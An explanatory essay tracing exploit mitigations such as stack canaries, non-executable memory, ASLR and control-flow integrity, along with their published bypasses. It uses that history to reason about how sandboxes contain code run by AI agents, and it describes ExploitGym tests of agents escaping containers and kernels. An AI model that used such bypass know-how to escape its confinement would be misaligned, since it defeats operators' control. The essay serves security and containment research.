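# What two decades of exploit mitigations predict about containing code execution by capable AI

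## How an attacker gets a program to run other code

An exploit mitigation makes a software bug harder to exploit without removing the bug. Most mitigations concern memory errors, bugs that let a program read or write memory outside the intended object, or after the program has freed that object. An attacker who can trigger a memory error may be able to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program carry out instructions the attacker chooses. Since the late 1990s, compiler writers, operating system vendors and chip makers have added a series of mitigations. Somebody has published a bypass for most of them, a way to reach the attacker's goal while the mitigation is on.

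This history matters for AI because AI models now work as agents that write and run programs and send input to other software. An agent's operator wants that code to stay inside the environment the operator chose for it. The software that confines the agent is largely ordinary operating systems, browsers and virtual machines, with the same kinds of bugs and mitigations that human attackers have studied for decades.

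### Memory, processes and privilege

A computer's memory is a row of numbered bytes, and each byte's number is its address. A pointer is an address that a program stores so that it can find data or code later. The best-known pointer to code is the return address, which is where a function resumes after a function it called finishes. The processor stores the return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's own variables.

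*Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a 2026 course page from Portland State University, traces this class of attack to two old design decisions. Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, so input bytes can end up running as code. And C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, leave it to the programmer to check that every write stays inside the intended object.

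A running program is a process. Unlike a process, the kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the machine. Harvard's course notes on operating systems describe how the hardware enforces this difference. A register in the processor records the current privilege level, and if a process attempts an instruction reserved for the kernel, the processor blocks it and hands control to the kernel, which usually stops the process. Each process also has its own map of memory, so a stray pointer in one process cannot reach the memory of another. A process that needs a file or a network connection must request it from the kernel through a system call, which enters the kernel only at fixed points. An attacker who takes over a process therefore gets only that process's rights, and needs another flaw to go further unless those rights were already too broad.

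### A passenger name that is too long

The lecture *Buffer Overflows* (Popa and Wagner, 2020) gives a harmless example in which an airline's booking record stores a passenger's name and, directly after it in memory, the travel class, "COACH". The program copies in the name the passenger types without checking its length. If Alice Smith types her surname with too many letters, the extra ones overwrite the first two letters of the travel class, which becomes "HHACH". By choosing the extra letters, she could change it to "FIRST".

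Only the program's own code has run here. It did all the writing, and it will later read the travel class and act on it as usual. The harm an overflow does depends on what is stored next to the buffer. Popa and Wagner go on to put other data there, including a variable that records whether the user has logged in.

### The attack model

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) generalises cases like this into a model that breaks an exploit into up to six steps and shows which kind of defence could stop each.

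The first two steps make up the memory error: a pointer becomes invalid, and then the program uses it. Using a pointer that has gone out of bounds, as in the booking record, is a spatial error. Using a dangling pointer, which points to an object the program has already freed, is a temporal error. This is dangerous because the program may since have put something else in the same place. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) adds another kind of error, reading memory that the program has reserved but not yet filled. Spatial errors are the older problem, but *DualGuard* (2026) counts them among the most common and most reliably exploitable flaws in software.

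In the third step, the attacker uses the invalid pointer to corrupt or reveal memory contents. If this corrupts another pointer, the attacker can go back to the first step with a better pointer. This loop is why a small bug can matter so much. According to Szekeres and colleagues, an attacker can turn any memory corruption error into a leak of memory contents, and can use one error to cause others.

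From the third step the paths divide towards four outcomes.

**Code corruption**, the most direct method, means overwriting the program's own instructions. Processors can mark the memory that holds code as read-only, which prevents this except in software that generates code while it runs, as every major browser does for JavaScript.

**A control-flow hijack** corrupts a code pointer, such as a return address, so that execution continues somewhere the programmer did not intend. It needs all six steps. After corrupting the pointer, the attacker has to supply the right destination (step four), the program has to follow the pointer by returning, calling or jumping (step five), and the code at the destination has to run (step six). In code injection, that code is new instructions the attacker has put into memory. In code reuse, it is instructions already in the program, either whole functions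 or short fragments strung together, run in an unintended order. Non-executable memory, the rule that the processor will not run data as code, stops injection. Szekeres and colleagues found no policy that could stop code reuse at the sixth step, since a program must be able to run its own code, so a defence against reuse has to act earlier.

**A data-only attack** changes a program's data and leaves its permitted control flow intact. The booking record is one example. Another, from the 2013 model, targets a variable called isAdmin, which the program sets to false and checks before it does anything privileged. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) lists four kinds of data that researchers attacked in early demonstrations on network servers: configuration settings, user identities, input that had already passed a check, and variables that hold the result of a decision.

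Later research shows that data-only attacks can do much more than flip an occasional flag. Chong describes work showing that a single memory error in a program with a suitable loop can, in principle, let an attacker make the program carry out any computation, using only operations it already performs. Chong also reports on a tool that constructed data-only attacks automatically. All of its attacks succeeded against non-executable memory and against control-flow integrity (CFI), a run-time check that jumps and returns go only to permitted targets. Neither defence stopped them because they ran no injected code and diverted no jumps. More than half of the attacks also got past address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable addresses. The rest presumably needed to know a particular address.

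**An information leak** reveals memory contents. Sometimes the attacker wants the contents themselves, such as a cryptographic key. More often the attacker uses the leak to achieve one of the other outcomes, because it reveals the addresses or secret values on which a mitigation relies.

Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, argues that control-flow hijacks get too much attention. Attackers divert control flow because it is the most convenient and powerful way to break a program's security, but it isn't the only way, so even perfect control-flow integrity (CFI) would not make a program secure. A mitigation can therefore work exactly as promised and still leave attackers another way to break the program's security.

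### Where defences act

Defences in this model fall into three groups. Some remove the error, some leave it in place but block a later step, and some confine the result if the attack succeeds.

| Steps in the model | What happens | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A pointer becomes invalid and the program uses it | Bounds checks, safe handling of freed memory, memory-safe languages |
| 3 | The program overwrites code, a code pointer or other data, or outputs data it should have kept | Read-only code, restrictions on what each write may touch |
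| 4 | The attacker supplies a useful address or value | Random addresses, encryption of data in memory |
| 5 | The program uses the corrupted value | Stack canaries and CFI for code pointers, data-flow checks for other data |
| 6 | The attacker's choice of code runs | Non-executable memory, against injected code only |
| After the attack | The attacker uses what the process was allowed to do | Sandboxes, file permissions, limits on system calls |

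Only memory safety, the top row of the table, deals with every outcome at once. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java rule out memory errors except in code marked as exempt. For existing C programs, Szekeres and colleagues found one combination of tools that enforced complete memory safety, but it made programs take more than twice as long to run. That slowdown helps explain why vendors shipped the defences lower in the table, which slow programs less. A typical one is the stack canary, a secret value that the compiler places before the return address. The program checks that the value is intact before the function returns. This check detects an overflow that runs straight along the stack, because the overflow damages the canary before it reaches the return address, but it misses a write that lands directly on the return address.

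In *Linux Kernel Self-Protection*, Cook (2017) put the average lifetime of a security bug at five years and argued that kernel developers should make whole classes of bugs impossible, because fixing them one at a time never ends. Dullien showed that simpler data structures can limit what an attacker gains from memory corruption without preventing the corruption itself. He wrote the same small password server in two ways and considered an attacker who could flip any one bit of memory. The version that kept its records in linked lists was exploitable, but he proved that the attacker gained nothing against the version that used a plain array.

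In a shorter account of the model, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) leave out sandboxes and file permissions because these "only confine" what an attacker can do after taking over a program. Such confinement is the main defence for someone who has to run code they do not trust. A sandbox limits what running code can reach. It depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must be correct for those limits to hold. On Linux this includes the kernel. As Cook points out, the kernel enforces the containers, access rules and system-call filters that keep processes apart, so an attacker who exploits it gets past all of them at once.

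### Deterministic and probabilistic defences

A deterministic defence, such as read-only memory or a bounds check on an array, blocks a step of an attack every time, and knowing a secret does not help the attacker get past it. A probabilistic defence, such as the stack canary or ASLR, depends on a secret that the attacker might guess or learn.

Szekeres and colleagues note that an attack on a probabilistic defence always has some chance of success, while a deterministic defence can reduce that chance to zero. In practice, leaks of secret values have mattered more than guesses. An attacker who reads the canary can write it back unchanged, and one who learns a single address in a randomised region can work out the others, because the region moves as a block. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* also says that randomisation makes every information leak more valuable. It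 recommends that developers plan for an attacker who can already read and write any kernel memory. A secret held in kernel memory gives no protection against that attacker.

Probabilistic defences are still useful. A wrong guess about the kernel's location tends to crash the machine, as Cook notes, and defenders notice crashes. Deterministic defences can also be incomplete. Non-executable memory always blocks injected code, but an attacker can get around it by reusing code already in memory. The distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences concerns how they work. It is not quite the same as the distinction between friction, which makes an attack tedious, and a hard barrier, which makes a step impossible without a further flaw.

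### How long a mitigation holds

Saying that a mitigation "lasted five years" means little unless the start and end are defined. Research on individual bugs met the same problem. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* distinguishes between a vulnerability's discovery, private exploitation, disclosure and exploitation by attackers in general, which need not happen in that order. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) applied a life-cycle model to three well-known vulnerabilities. Arbaugh wrote on a University of Maryland page about the study that scripting an attack to run automatically, rather than disclosing the bug, appeared to drive break-ins.

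For mitigations, three intervals keep these events apart:

- **From publication to first public bypass.** This runs from the first public description of a mitigation to the first public demonstration that an attacker can get round it, even in a single program.
- **From default deployment to first general bypass.** This starts when a major product ships with the mitigation switched on. It ends when somebody publishes a method that works against programs with the mitigation in general, and does not depend on a slip in one implementation. The interval is negative if the method came first.
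- **From default deployment to routine use in real attacks.** This ends when attackers use the bypass as a matter of course, which is the hardest of these dates to fix.

All three intervals tend to overstate how long a mitigation held. Attackers who find a bypass have good reason to keep it secret, so the mitigation may have first failed before the public date.

### Two meanings of unsanctioned computation

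Unsanctioned computation is code that a model causes to run in a place, with privileges, or for a purpose that its operator did not allow. A model that misuses code within its permitted place and privileges crosses no boundary, so exploit mitigations don't apply. A model that does cross a boundary can start from either of two quite different points.

A model that is only allowed to send data to a program, such as by submitting a file or filling in a form, may be able to take over that program and run its own computations if the program is flawed. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an exploit as a program written in the form of crafted input, with the target's bugs and ordinary features as its instruction set. Together, these bugs and features make up a "weird machine" that nobody meant to build.

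The operator may also let the model run code in one place, and the model may then get code to run elsewhere or with more privilege. It does not always need a memory error to do this, since a misconfigured sandbox or a password left within its reach may be enough.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in both situations. It defines unauthorised code execution as running code with privileges that the intended security model should have put out of reach. In 520 of the tasks, the agent can send input to an ordinary program, such as the video software FFmpeg, running in a separate container, and succeeds only if it gets code to run there. In another 193, the agent already has a sandboxed process on a Linux machine and has to break out through the kernel. A further 185 use V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. These are closer to the kernel tasks, because a JavaScript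 engine is meant to run strangers' scripts within limits.

How much a mitigation helps depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker who can only send data to a distant server has to get leaked information back over the network, which Szekeres and colleagues describe as traditionally very hard. In the browser attacks they examined, the attacker's own script read the leaked addresses on the victim's machine and built the rest of the exploit there. Cook makes a similar point about KASLR, which is ASLR for an operating system kernel. Programs already running on a machine have had many ways to find the kernel's location, so KASLR does more for a router, which runs no outsiders' programs, than for a computer that runs them. An AI agent with its own process is in the same position as those local programs.

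## 1997 to 2014: stack canaries, non-executable memory and random layouts

*StackGuard*, a 1998 USENIX Security paper by Cowan, Pu and colleagues, describes the usual exploit of the 1990s. The attacker gave a program an input containing machine instructions, which the program copied into a buffer on the stack. The input was too long for the buffer, so the excess overwrote the function's return address with the address of those instructions, and the processor ran them when the function returned. Attackers mostly targeted Unix programs running as root, the account with full control of the machine.

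Meer's history *Memory Corruption Attacks* (2010) begins with a 1972 study for the US Air Force that described code injection through unchecked addresses. The Morris worm spread partly through a stack overflow in November 1988, and in November 1996 the hacker magazine Phrack published Aleph One's tutorial on "smashing the stack". Cowan and colleagues wrote that, with step-by-step guides in circulation, an attacker only had to find a poorly checked buffer in a privileged program and build the exploit.

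Such an exploit works only if the program doesn't detect that its return address has changed, the processor will run instructions stored on the stack, and the attacker knows where in memory those instructions are. Stack canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR each remove one of these conditions.

### Stack canaries

Crispin Cowan announced StackGuard on 18 December 1997 on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published security flaws. StackGuard was a change of fewer than 100 lines to GCC, a free C compiler. In a program compiled with StackGuard, every function puts a random value, called a canary, on the stack between its local variables and its return address, and compares it with a stored copy before returning. If the two differ, the program stops at once, because nobody can tell what else the overflow has damaged. The program picks a new canary for each function every time it starts.

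The design assumes that the return address is intact whenever the canary is. Cowan and colleagues admitted that this is not always true, but argued that it holds for buffer overflows, where the attacker can only make "a linear, sequential write of bytes to memory".

They tested StackGuard on eight programs with known exploits. Without it, every exploit opened a command shell, seven of them as root. With it, all eight failed, including two for bugs that became public only after the team had built the compiler. But the exploits for SuperProbe, a tool that identifies graphics hardware, and the Perl interpreter failed only because the canaries had shifted other things in memory. Instead of a return address, the first overwrote a function pointer and the second overwrote data outside the stack. Adjusted versions of both gave root access again. The paper that introduced StackGuard therefore also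 reported the first bypasses, if defeating it in one vulnerable program counts as a bypass.

The same paper tested a stricter version, MemGuard, which made the return address read-only while its function was running. MemGuard did not rely on a secret value that an attacker might guess, and it also stopped the SuperProbe attack, though not the one on Perl. It made function calls take 5,400 to 8,800 per cent longer, against 69 to 125 per cent for the canary. In a test on a real program, GCC, compilation took 7 per cent longer with canaries and about three times as long with the faster form of MemGuard. Later compilers adopted the canary.

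Criticism came within a day. According to Meer, Tim Newsham wrote to Bugtraq on 19 December that an attacker could corrupt local variables instead, or get the program to reveal the canary. Steve Bellovin recalled an early version of Unix in which the variable recording that a user had logged in was next to an input buffer. In a reply the same day, Cowan (1997) said that StackGuard protected only the return address. He thought that a 32-bit canary that changed each time the program started would be very hard to guess, and that a leak was the more plausible danger.

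*Bypassing StackGuard and StackShield* (Bulba and Kil3r, May 2000) broke the assumption that an attacker has to write sequentially through the canary to reach the return address. StackShield was a similar tool to StackGuard that kept a second copy of the return address. The attack used a pointer stored between the buffer and the canary. Once an overflow has changed that pointer, the program's next write through it can go anywhere in memory, including to a return address or another code pointer, without altering the canary. The paper showed that this could work even where the stack was non-executable.

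Core Security's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Stack Smashing Protection Technologies* (2002) explained that a canary does not protect anything between the buffer and itself. The program also checks the canary only when the function is about to return, so it never catches an attack that finishes earlier. StackGuard and StackShield also left the saved frame pointer unguarded, which the calling function uses to find its own variables. StackGuard's developers promised to move the canary to cover the frame pointer, but replied that attacks which succeed before the function exits were outside the threat StackGuard was meant to address.

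ProPolice, one of the products that Core Security examined, resisted all four of the company's attack methods. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) explains that ProPolice, written by Hiroaki Etoh, adds canaries but also rearranges each function's variables and copies function pointers to a place that an overflowing buffer does not reach. An overflow can then overwrite less that is useful to an attacker before it reaches the canary. By 2004, OpenBSD, a Unix system known for its attention to security, included ProPolice.

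Microsoft went through the same sequence faster. It released its own canary, the /GS compiler option, on 13 February 2002. The next day the security firm Cigital published a bypass that overwrote neighbouring variables, and remarked that Microsoft could have learned about such attacks from the StackGuard literature. Microsoft began moving buffers away from other variables in its 2003 compiler. In August 2004 it shipped Windows XP Service Pack 2, in which Windows itself was compiled with /GS. This made canaries a default on the most widely used desktop system.

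Compilers do not give every function a canary. Cowan and colleagues suggested leaving out functions that never take the address of a variable on the stack, because an overflow always works through an array, and code reaches an array by its address. GCC's later options follow similar reasoning. The ordinary option covers functions with a buffer of at least eight bytes, and the "strong" option adds functions with any local array or with a local variable whose address the code uses. Leaving functions out saves time, but protection then depends on whether the compiler correctly identifies the functions at risk. It also depends on how other people compiled the libraries a program uses. In the 1998 tests, recompiling the program umount with StackGuard did not stop the attack, because the bug was in the shared C library. The attack failed only after the team recompiled the library too.

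By the early 2010s, attackers could often ignore the canary. Szekeres and colleagues tabulated six exploits from 2011 and 2012 against programs such as Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. In all six, the attacker took control through a function pointer or a table of function pointers, which the canary does not guard.

### Non-executable memory

Eight months before StackGuard, a programmer known as Solar Designer had targeted the injected instructions instead. *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission* (Solar Designer, 1997), published on 12 April 1997, stopped programs from running code on the stack. The common x86 processors of the time could not mark a single page of memory as readable but not executable. They did have segments, large ranges of addresses with their own limits, so he shortened the segment from which a program could run code to exclude the stack.

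Some legitimate software needed the stack to be executable. Linux put a few instructions there to resume a program after a signal, an interruption by the operating system, and GCC sometimes put code there for functions defined inside other functions. Cowan and colleagues write that the patch allowed execution while a signal handler ran, and permanently turned the protection off for a process that used GCC's feature. They thought an attacker might be able to exploit either exception.

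The patch was designed to stop attackers who inject their own code. Solar Designer's first message already noted that some programs might contain code an attacker could use instead, and that other areas of memory remained executable. In June, Solar Designer (1997) told Linux kernel developers in *Non-executable stack patch* that returning into the C library was probably the best way round his patch. This library, libc, is loaded into almost every Unix program and includes a function that runs any shell command it receives. An attacker who replaces the return address with that function's address and supplies a command needs no injected code.

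Solar Designer published the first working exploits of this kind in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* on 10 August 1997, 120 days after the patch. The same message included a countermeasure, which moved shared libraries to addresses that contain a zero byte. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a text string. Many overflows happen while a program copies a string, and the copy stops at the first zero, so an attacker could no longer write a library address and then the command after it. He conceded that a harder attack might still succeed.

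Solar Designer never presented the patch as a hard barrier. In the June message he argued that it was useful because an attacker had to know the exact version of the victim's library. If an attack from a web page was built for the wrong version, it would crash the visitor's browser, and he doubted that the visitor would come back for a second try. Openwall's *Linux kernel patch*, his project's documentation, calls it "an extra layer of security" and advises users to fix known bugs regardless. When a later Bugtraq thread discussed how to defeat the patch, he wrote a three-question FAQ saying that it could be bypassed, that it was still worth using, and that users should fix known overflows anyway.

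PaX, another set of changes to Linux, extended the rule beyond the stack in October 2000, when its first release made other pages of data non-executable. The full rule, known as W^X for "write or execute", is that a page of memory may be writable or executable but never both. Enforcing it at first slowed programs considerably on x86 processors without an execute bit for each page. In 2002 PaX added a method based on segments that avoided almost all of the slowdown but split the address space equally between code and data. OpenBSD had W^X by 2004.

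PaX had closed another gap in November 2000 by restricting the system calls a program can use to make memory executable. Without that restriction, an attacker can reuse existing code to turn the protection off, as happened on Windows. Microsoft introduced non-executable memory under the name Data Execution Prevention (DEP) with Windows XP Service Pack 2 on 25 August 2004, at first mainly for Windows' own components. In October 2005 Matt Miller and Ken Johnson published a bypass that used existing Windows functions to disable DEP, after which an attacker could run injected code.

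### From library functions to any computation

For the first few years, code reuse looked weaker than code injection. In August 1997 Solar Designer thought that an attacker facing his revised patch could call only a single library function. In December 2001 Nergal showed how to chain several functions in a Phrack article, half of which was about PaX. An attacker limited to whole functions could still do only what those functions did, and a defender might hope to remove or hide the dangerous ones.

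In September 2005 Sebastian Krahmer described an attack on 64-bit x86 systems that reused short chunks of existing code rather than whole functions. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed more generally that the standard C library contained enough short instruction sequences ending in a return instruction for an attacker to build any computation from them, including loops and conditional branches. Researchers call the sequences gadgets and the technique return-oriented programming. Each return passes control to the next gadget, and the list of addresses on the stack serves as the program.

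This changed minds because defenders had hoped that a few dangerous functions were the problem, and it showed that an attacker did not need to call any function at all. On x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length, useful sequences can even begin in the middle of an instruction that the compiler produced. Szekeres and colleagues report that large bodies of code usually contain enough gadgets for any computation, and that tools can assemble such exploits automatically. They also report that proposals to remove gadgets from programs made attacks harder but left some useful gadgets in place, and that attackers could still reuse complete functions. Non-executable memory therefore limits attackers to code that is already executable, but they can still use that code to perform almost any computation.

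W^X also needed an exception for just-in-time compilers, which browsers use to turn JavaScript into machine code while a page is open. Szekeres and colleagues note that the new code is on a writable page for a period, during which an attacker with a memory error can change it. A script can also influence the machine code that the compiler produces. In an attack called JIT spraying, the attacker fills memory with many copies of such code, so that a jump to a guessed address is likely to hit one. Browser makers accepted these risks because users wanted fast web pages, even though browsers are among the programs that most often run code from strangers.

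### Random layouts

To reuse code, an attacker must know where it is. On 31 July 2001 PaX introduced ASLR, which adds a random offset to the addresses of a program's code, data and stack each time the program starts. According to its documentation, some exploits would "fail with a quantifiable probability" and defenders would be able to detect the failures.

On 32-bit x86 Linux, PaX had little room to randomise addresses. Of the 32 bits in an address, 12 give the position within a page of memory, and PaX could not change them without reworking how the system managed memory. It kept another four fixed so that programs could still find large unbroken stretches of addresses. That left 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible positions, for the area that contained the shared libraries. PaX randomised 24 bits of the stack's address.

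Shacham, Page and colleagues tested whether this was enough by attacking the Apache web server, version 1.3.29, on Linux with both PaX ASLR and W^X. That version had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module for Apache. They attacked from a second computer over an ordinary local network. Earlier code-reuse attacks would have needed to guess the positions of both the stack and the library, which meant searching 25 or even 40 bits, depending on the method. The team used addresses that Apache had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the library's 16 bits.

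Two features of the system made the guessing practical. Apache handles visitors in child processes, which are copies of a parent process and share its layout. A wrong guess crashed a child, and Apache replaced it with another copy, so the attacker could try the next position against an unchanged target. Because PaX moved the library as one block, a single correct guess was enough. In ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. The expected traffic was only 6.4 megabytes.

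The team had planted the bug, so the experiment measures what ASLR adds once an attacker has a usable overflow. Ten trials give only a rough average, but the expected number of guesses can be calculated without them. With *n* random bits there are 2ⁿ possible positions. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can rule out each wrong guess and will find the right position after (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average, or about half the number of positions. For 16 bits that is about 32,768 tries.

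Suppose instead that the program restarts with a new layout after every crash. A wrong guess then teaches the attacker nothing, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ and the expected number of tries is 2ⁿ, or 65,536 with 16 random bits. Changing the layout after every guess therefore doubles the expected number of tries, the same as adding one random bit. It also removes the guarantee of success, since an attacker still has a 37 per cent chance of failing in all of the first 65,536 tries. The same formula applies to a canary that changes at each start. Four billion guesses at a 32-bit canary have about a 60 per cent chance of success, although Cowan had written that the probability would approach one.

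The table applies these formulas to other amounts of randomness. The last column scales up the average time from the Apache experiment, assuming a fixed layout and the same rate of guessing.

| Random bits | Expected guesses, fixed layout | Expected guesses, new layout after each try | Average time at the 2004 rate, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 58 minutes |
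| 28 | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 | 10 days |
| 40 | about 550 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought a 32-bit program could practically have at most 20 bits of randomness in its memory layout when it starts, which would have delayed the attack by less than an hour. They judged that 28 bits would make the attack infeasible. At the 2004 rate, an attack against 28 bits would take ten days and about 27 gigabytes of traffic, which is slow but possible if nobody is watching. The protection therefore depends partly on an administrator being likely to notice more than a hundred million crashes. They made a similar argument about 64-bit computers, where they expected at least 40 random bits and thought an attack of that size was "unlikely to go unnoticed".

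PaX's developers had recommended pairing ASLR with a program that watches for crashes and responds to them. Shacham and colleagues were sceptical because an automatic shutdown would let anyone with a crashing bug take a site offline, and an administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds. Even experts struggle to tell a harmless crash from an exploitable one. In 2002, Apache's developers said for several days that a bug could only cause a crash on 32-bit systems, until somebody released a working exploit. An attacker could also stay below the alarm's threshold, for instance by making nine attempts a minute if ten would trigger it.

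That last objection is weaker when the layout has more random bits. At nine guesses a minute, finding a fixed 16-bit layout takes two and a half days on average, but a 28-bit layout takes about 28 years. An attacker with many targets or source addresses can do better, but limiting guesses and adding positions multiply each other's effect. *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (pageexec, 2004), by the developer of PaX, complains of "glaring mistakes" in the study but calls it a generally good overview.

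Microsoft turned ASLR on in Windows Vista, released to the public on 30 January 2007. At a conference that March, Ollie Whitehouse presented weaknesses in how randomly Vista placed some areas of memory. Szekeres and colleagues found in 2013 that most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries but loaded the main program at a fixed address. To randomise that address too, developers had to compile the program in a form that ran about 10 per cent slower on average, and most did not. An attacker could take all the code they needed from the main program.

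### Leaks and finer randomisation

More random bits make addresses harder to guess, but they don't help once a program reveals an address. An author writing as Tyler Durden showed this in Phrack on 28 July 2002, just under a year after PaX introduced ASLR. He overwrote only part of an address to make a program disclose information about its own layout. That September, the Slapper worm attacked web servers through a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, using leaked memory contents to make its exploit reliable.

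By the early 2010s, attackers usually defeated DEP and ASLR by combining an information leak with return-oriented programming. All six exploits in the table by Szekeres and colleagues did this. Five of them read the addresses with a script written in JavaScript or Flash's scripting language. In three, the attacker corrupted the stored length of a text string, so that reading the string also returned the memory beyond it. The sixth exploit, against the file server ProFTPD, could not use a script. It changed a pointer that normally led to a routine status message, so that the server sent back other memory contents instead of the message.

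Scripts also helped attackers guess addresses. In November 2004 Berend-Jan Wever released an Internet Explorer exploit that used heap spraying, which fills a large part of memory with copies of the attacker's data. The entropy calculation holds only if a single position is right. If a script can fill a tenth of the possible positions, one guess in ten succeeds, however many random bits the address has.

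One leaked address revealed the location of everything in a library, so researchers tried to randomise the layout within libraries. Some proposals shuffled functions, and others shuffled instructions or small blocks of code, so that the location of one piece would not reveal the next. The 2004 study had already pointed out that shuffling functions does not help against an attacker who needs only one of them. Szekeres and colleagues raised the same objection to later, finer-grained schemes, which assume that an exploit needs many gadgets. Sometimes a single gadget or function is enough, and an attacker can learn its address from a leak.

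Two attacks went further by showing that even an exploit that needs many gadgets could work against a shuffled program. In 2013 Kevin Snow and colleagues presented just-in-time code reuse, which broke the assumption that attackers cannot read code while the program runs. Their script used a memory leak repeatedly to read the program's code on the victim's machine, searched that code for gadgets and assembled the exploit on the spot, however finely the defender had shuffled the code. In 2014 Andrea Bittau and colleagues showed that attackers do not need to know the program beforehand. They had no copy of the program and attacked network servers that, like Apache in 2004, replace a crashed process with one that has the same layout and the same canary. They learned enough about the program from crashes and responses to find gadgets in it.

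By 2014 all three defences were standard. *On the effectiveness of NX, SSP, RenewSSP and ASLR* (Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll, 2014) notes that Android, Linux and Windows all offered them, and argues that researchers must keep reassessing them to avoid a false sense of security. It also covers RenewSSP, a canary variant that gives child processes new values to address the weakness of servers that copy themselves after a crash.

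Non-executable memory changed least of the three. Almost all modern processors enforce it in hardware with negligible overhead. It still stops code injection, but the attackers in all six exploits of 2011 and 2012 achieved arbitrary code execution with instructions already in the program.

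## 2005 to 2026: checking jumps and signing pointers

Attackers who reuse a program's own code still have to divert it from its normal path, usually by corrupting a return address or a function pointer. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed checking where each of these pointers leads just before the program follows it.

Most jumps and calls have a fixed destination written into the code, which an attacker cannot change if the code is read-only. Indirect jumps, calls and returns are vulnerable because the program reads their destinations from memory as it runs. In the 2005 design, a tool works out before the program runs which destinations each of these instructions may have, and records them in a control-flow graph. The tool then rewrites the program, putting a numeric label at each permitted destination and a short check before each indirect transfer. If the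 destination does not carry the expected label, the program stops.

Reading the labels does not help an attacker. Abadi and colleagues proved, for a simplified processor, that an attacker who can change all of the program's data at any time still cannot make execution leave the control-flow graph. The guarantee holds only if the label values appear nowhere else in the code, the attacker cannot modify code, and the processor will not run data as code. CFI therefore depends on non-executable memory, but unlike ASLR it still works after an information leak.

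On standard benchmarks, the checks made programs run 16 per cent longer on average and 45 per cent longer at worst. The team also examined known exploits by hand, including those of the Blaster and Slammer worms, and judged that CFI would have stopped all except the Nimda worm and a few like it. These exceptions made a program misread its input, such as a web address, and launch a command shell along a path that the graph allowed.

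### How loose a policy can be

CFI is only as strict as its graph. For example, an imaginary photo editor might have an Edit menu that calls the functions *rotate* or *crop* through one pointer, and a File menu that calls *save* or *delete* through another. All four take a picture as input. When it starts, the editor also calls *log* and *run* through pointers. Both take a line of text, which *log* writes to a file and *run* executes as a command. An attacker might then corrupt the Edit menu's pointer.

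| Policy | What the Edit menu's pointer can reach |
|---|---|
| No CFI | Any executable code, including the middle of a function |
| One label for every function called through a pointer | All six functions |
| Functions that take the same type of input | *rotate*, *crop*, *save*, *delete* |
| Exact graph | *rotate*, *crop* |

Under the one-label policy, the attacker can make the Edit menu call *run*, and if they also control the picture's contents, they can choose the command. Checking the input type prevents this, but the attacker may still be able to make the rotate option delete the picture.

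Returns cause a further problem. Suppose both menus call a function named *redraw*. Even the exact graph lets *redraw* return to either menu, because either may have called it. Abadi and colleagues solved this with a shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address in memory that the attacker cannot write to, so *redraw* can return only to the menu that called it.

Designers accept loose graphs because no analysis can compute an exact graph for every program, and a check that omits a legitimate destination will stop a working program. Abadi and colleagues' own version let an indirect call go to any function whose address the program used. They argued that even one or two labels for a whole program would give significant guarantees, because attackers could no longer jump into the middle of functions.

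### Attacks that obey the policy

In May 2014, Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues showed in *Out Of Control* that an attacker could get past loose CFI, even though it rules out more than 98 per cent of the places the attacker could otherwise jump to. They worked within the rules of CCFIR, which uses three labels and was the strictest of three practical designs. They looked for useful pieces of code that begin where those rules allow, at the start of a function or just after a call. Such pieces are longer than the gadgets used in return-oriented programming and have more unwanted side effects, but the team combined enough of them to write a working exploit for Internet Explorer 8 that kept to CCFIR's rules. They also found plenty of suitable code in Firefox 24 and Microsoft Office 2013.

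Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion about coarse policies later that year in *Stitching the Gadgets*. Measuring these policies by the percentage of targets they removed had made them look stronger than they were. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Control-Flow Bending* that removing 99 per cent of the targets in a program with ten megabytes of code still leaves about 100,000, and an attack needs only a few.

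Microsoft first released Control Flow Guard, its version of CFI for Windows, in November 2014. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) explain in *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* that it works like the one-label policy. The compiler lists the functions that a program may call indirectly, and Windows turns the list into a map that it can check quickly. An indirect call may go to any function on the list, and returns are not checked. A general way to bypass such policies had already been public for six months when Microsoft released Control Flow Guard. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Microsoft stopped paying rewards for Control Flow Guard bypasses in 2018. The planned successor, eXtended Flow Guard, also compares function types, but in 2024 Becker and colleagues found it only in preview versions of Windows.

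The 2014 attacks left open whether a stricter graph would solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues considered the strictest fixed policy that still lets a program work, which permits a jump only if some harmless run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this policy, so they checked by hand that each step of their attacks obeyed it. They examined six programs and assumed that the attacker could write anywhere in memory at one point during the run.

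Without a shadow stack, they found a way to execute arbitrary code in all six programs. With a shadow stack, they still found a way in Apache, the network analyser Wireshark and smbclient (a program for using remote file servers), but not in the web server nginx, the document viewer Xpdf or the MySQL database client.

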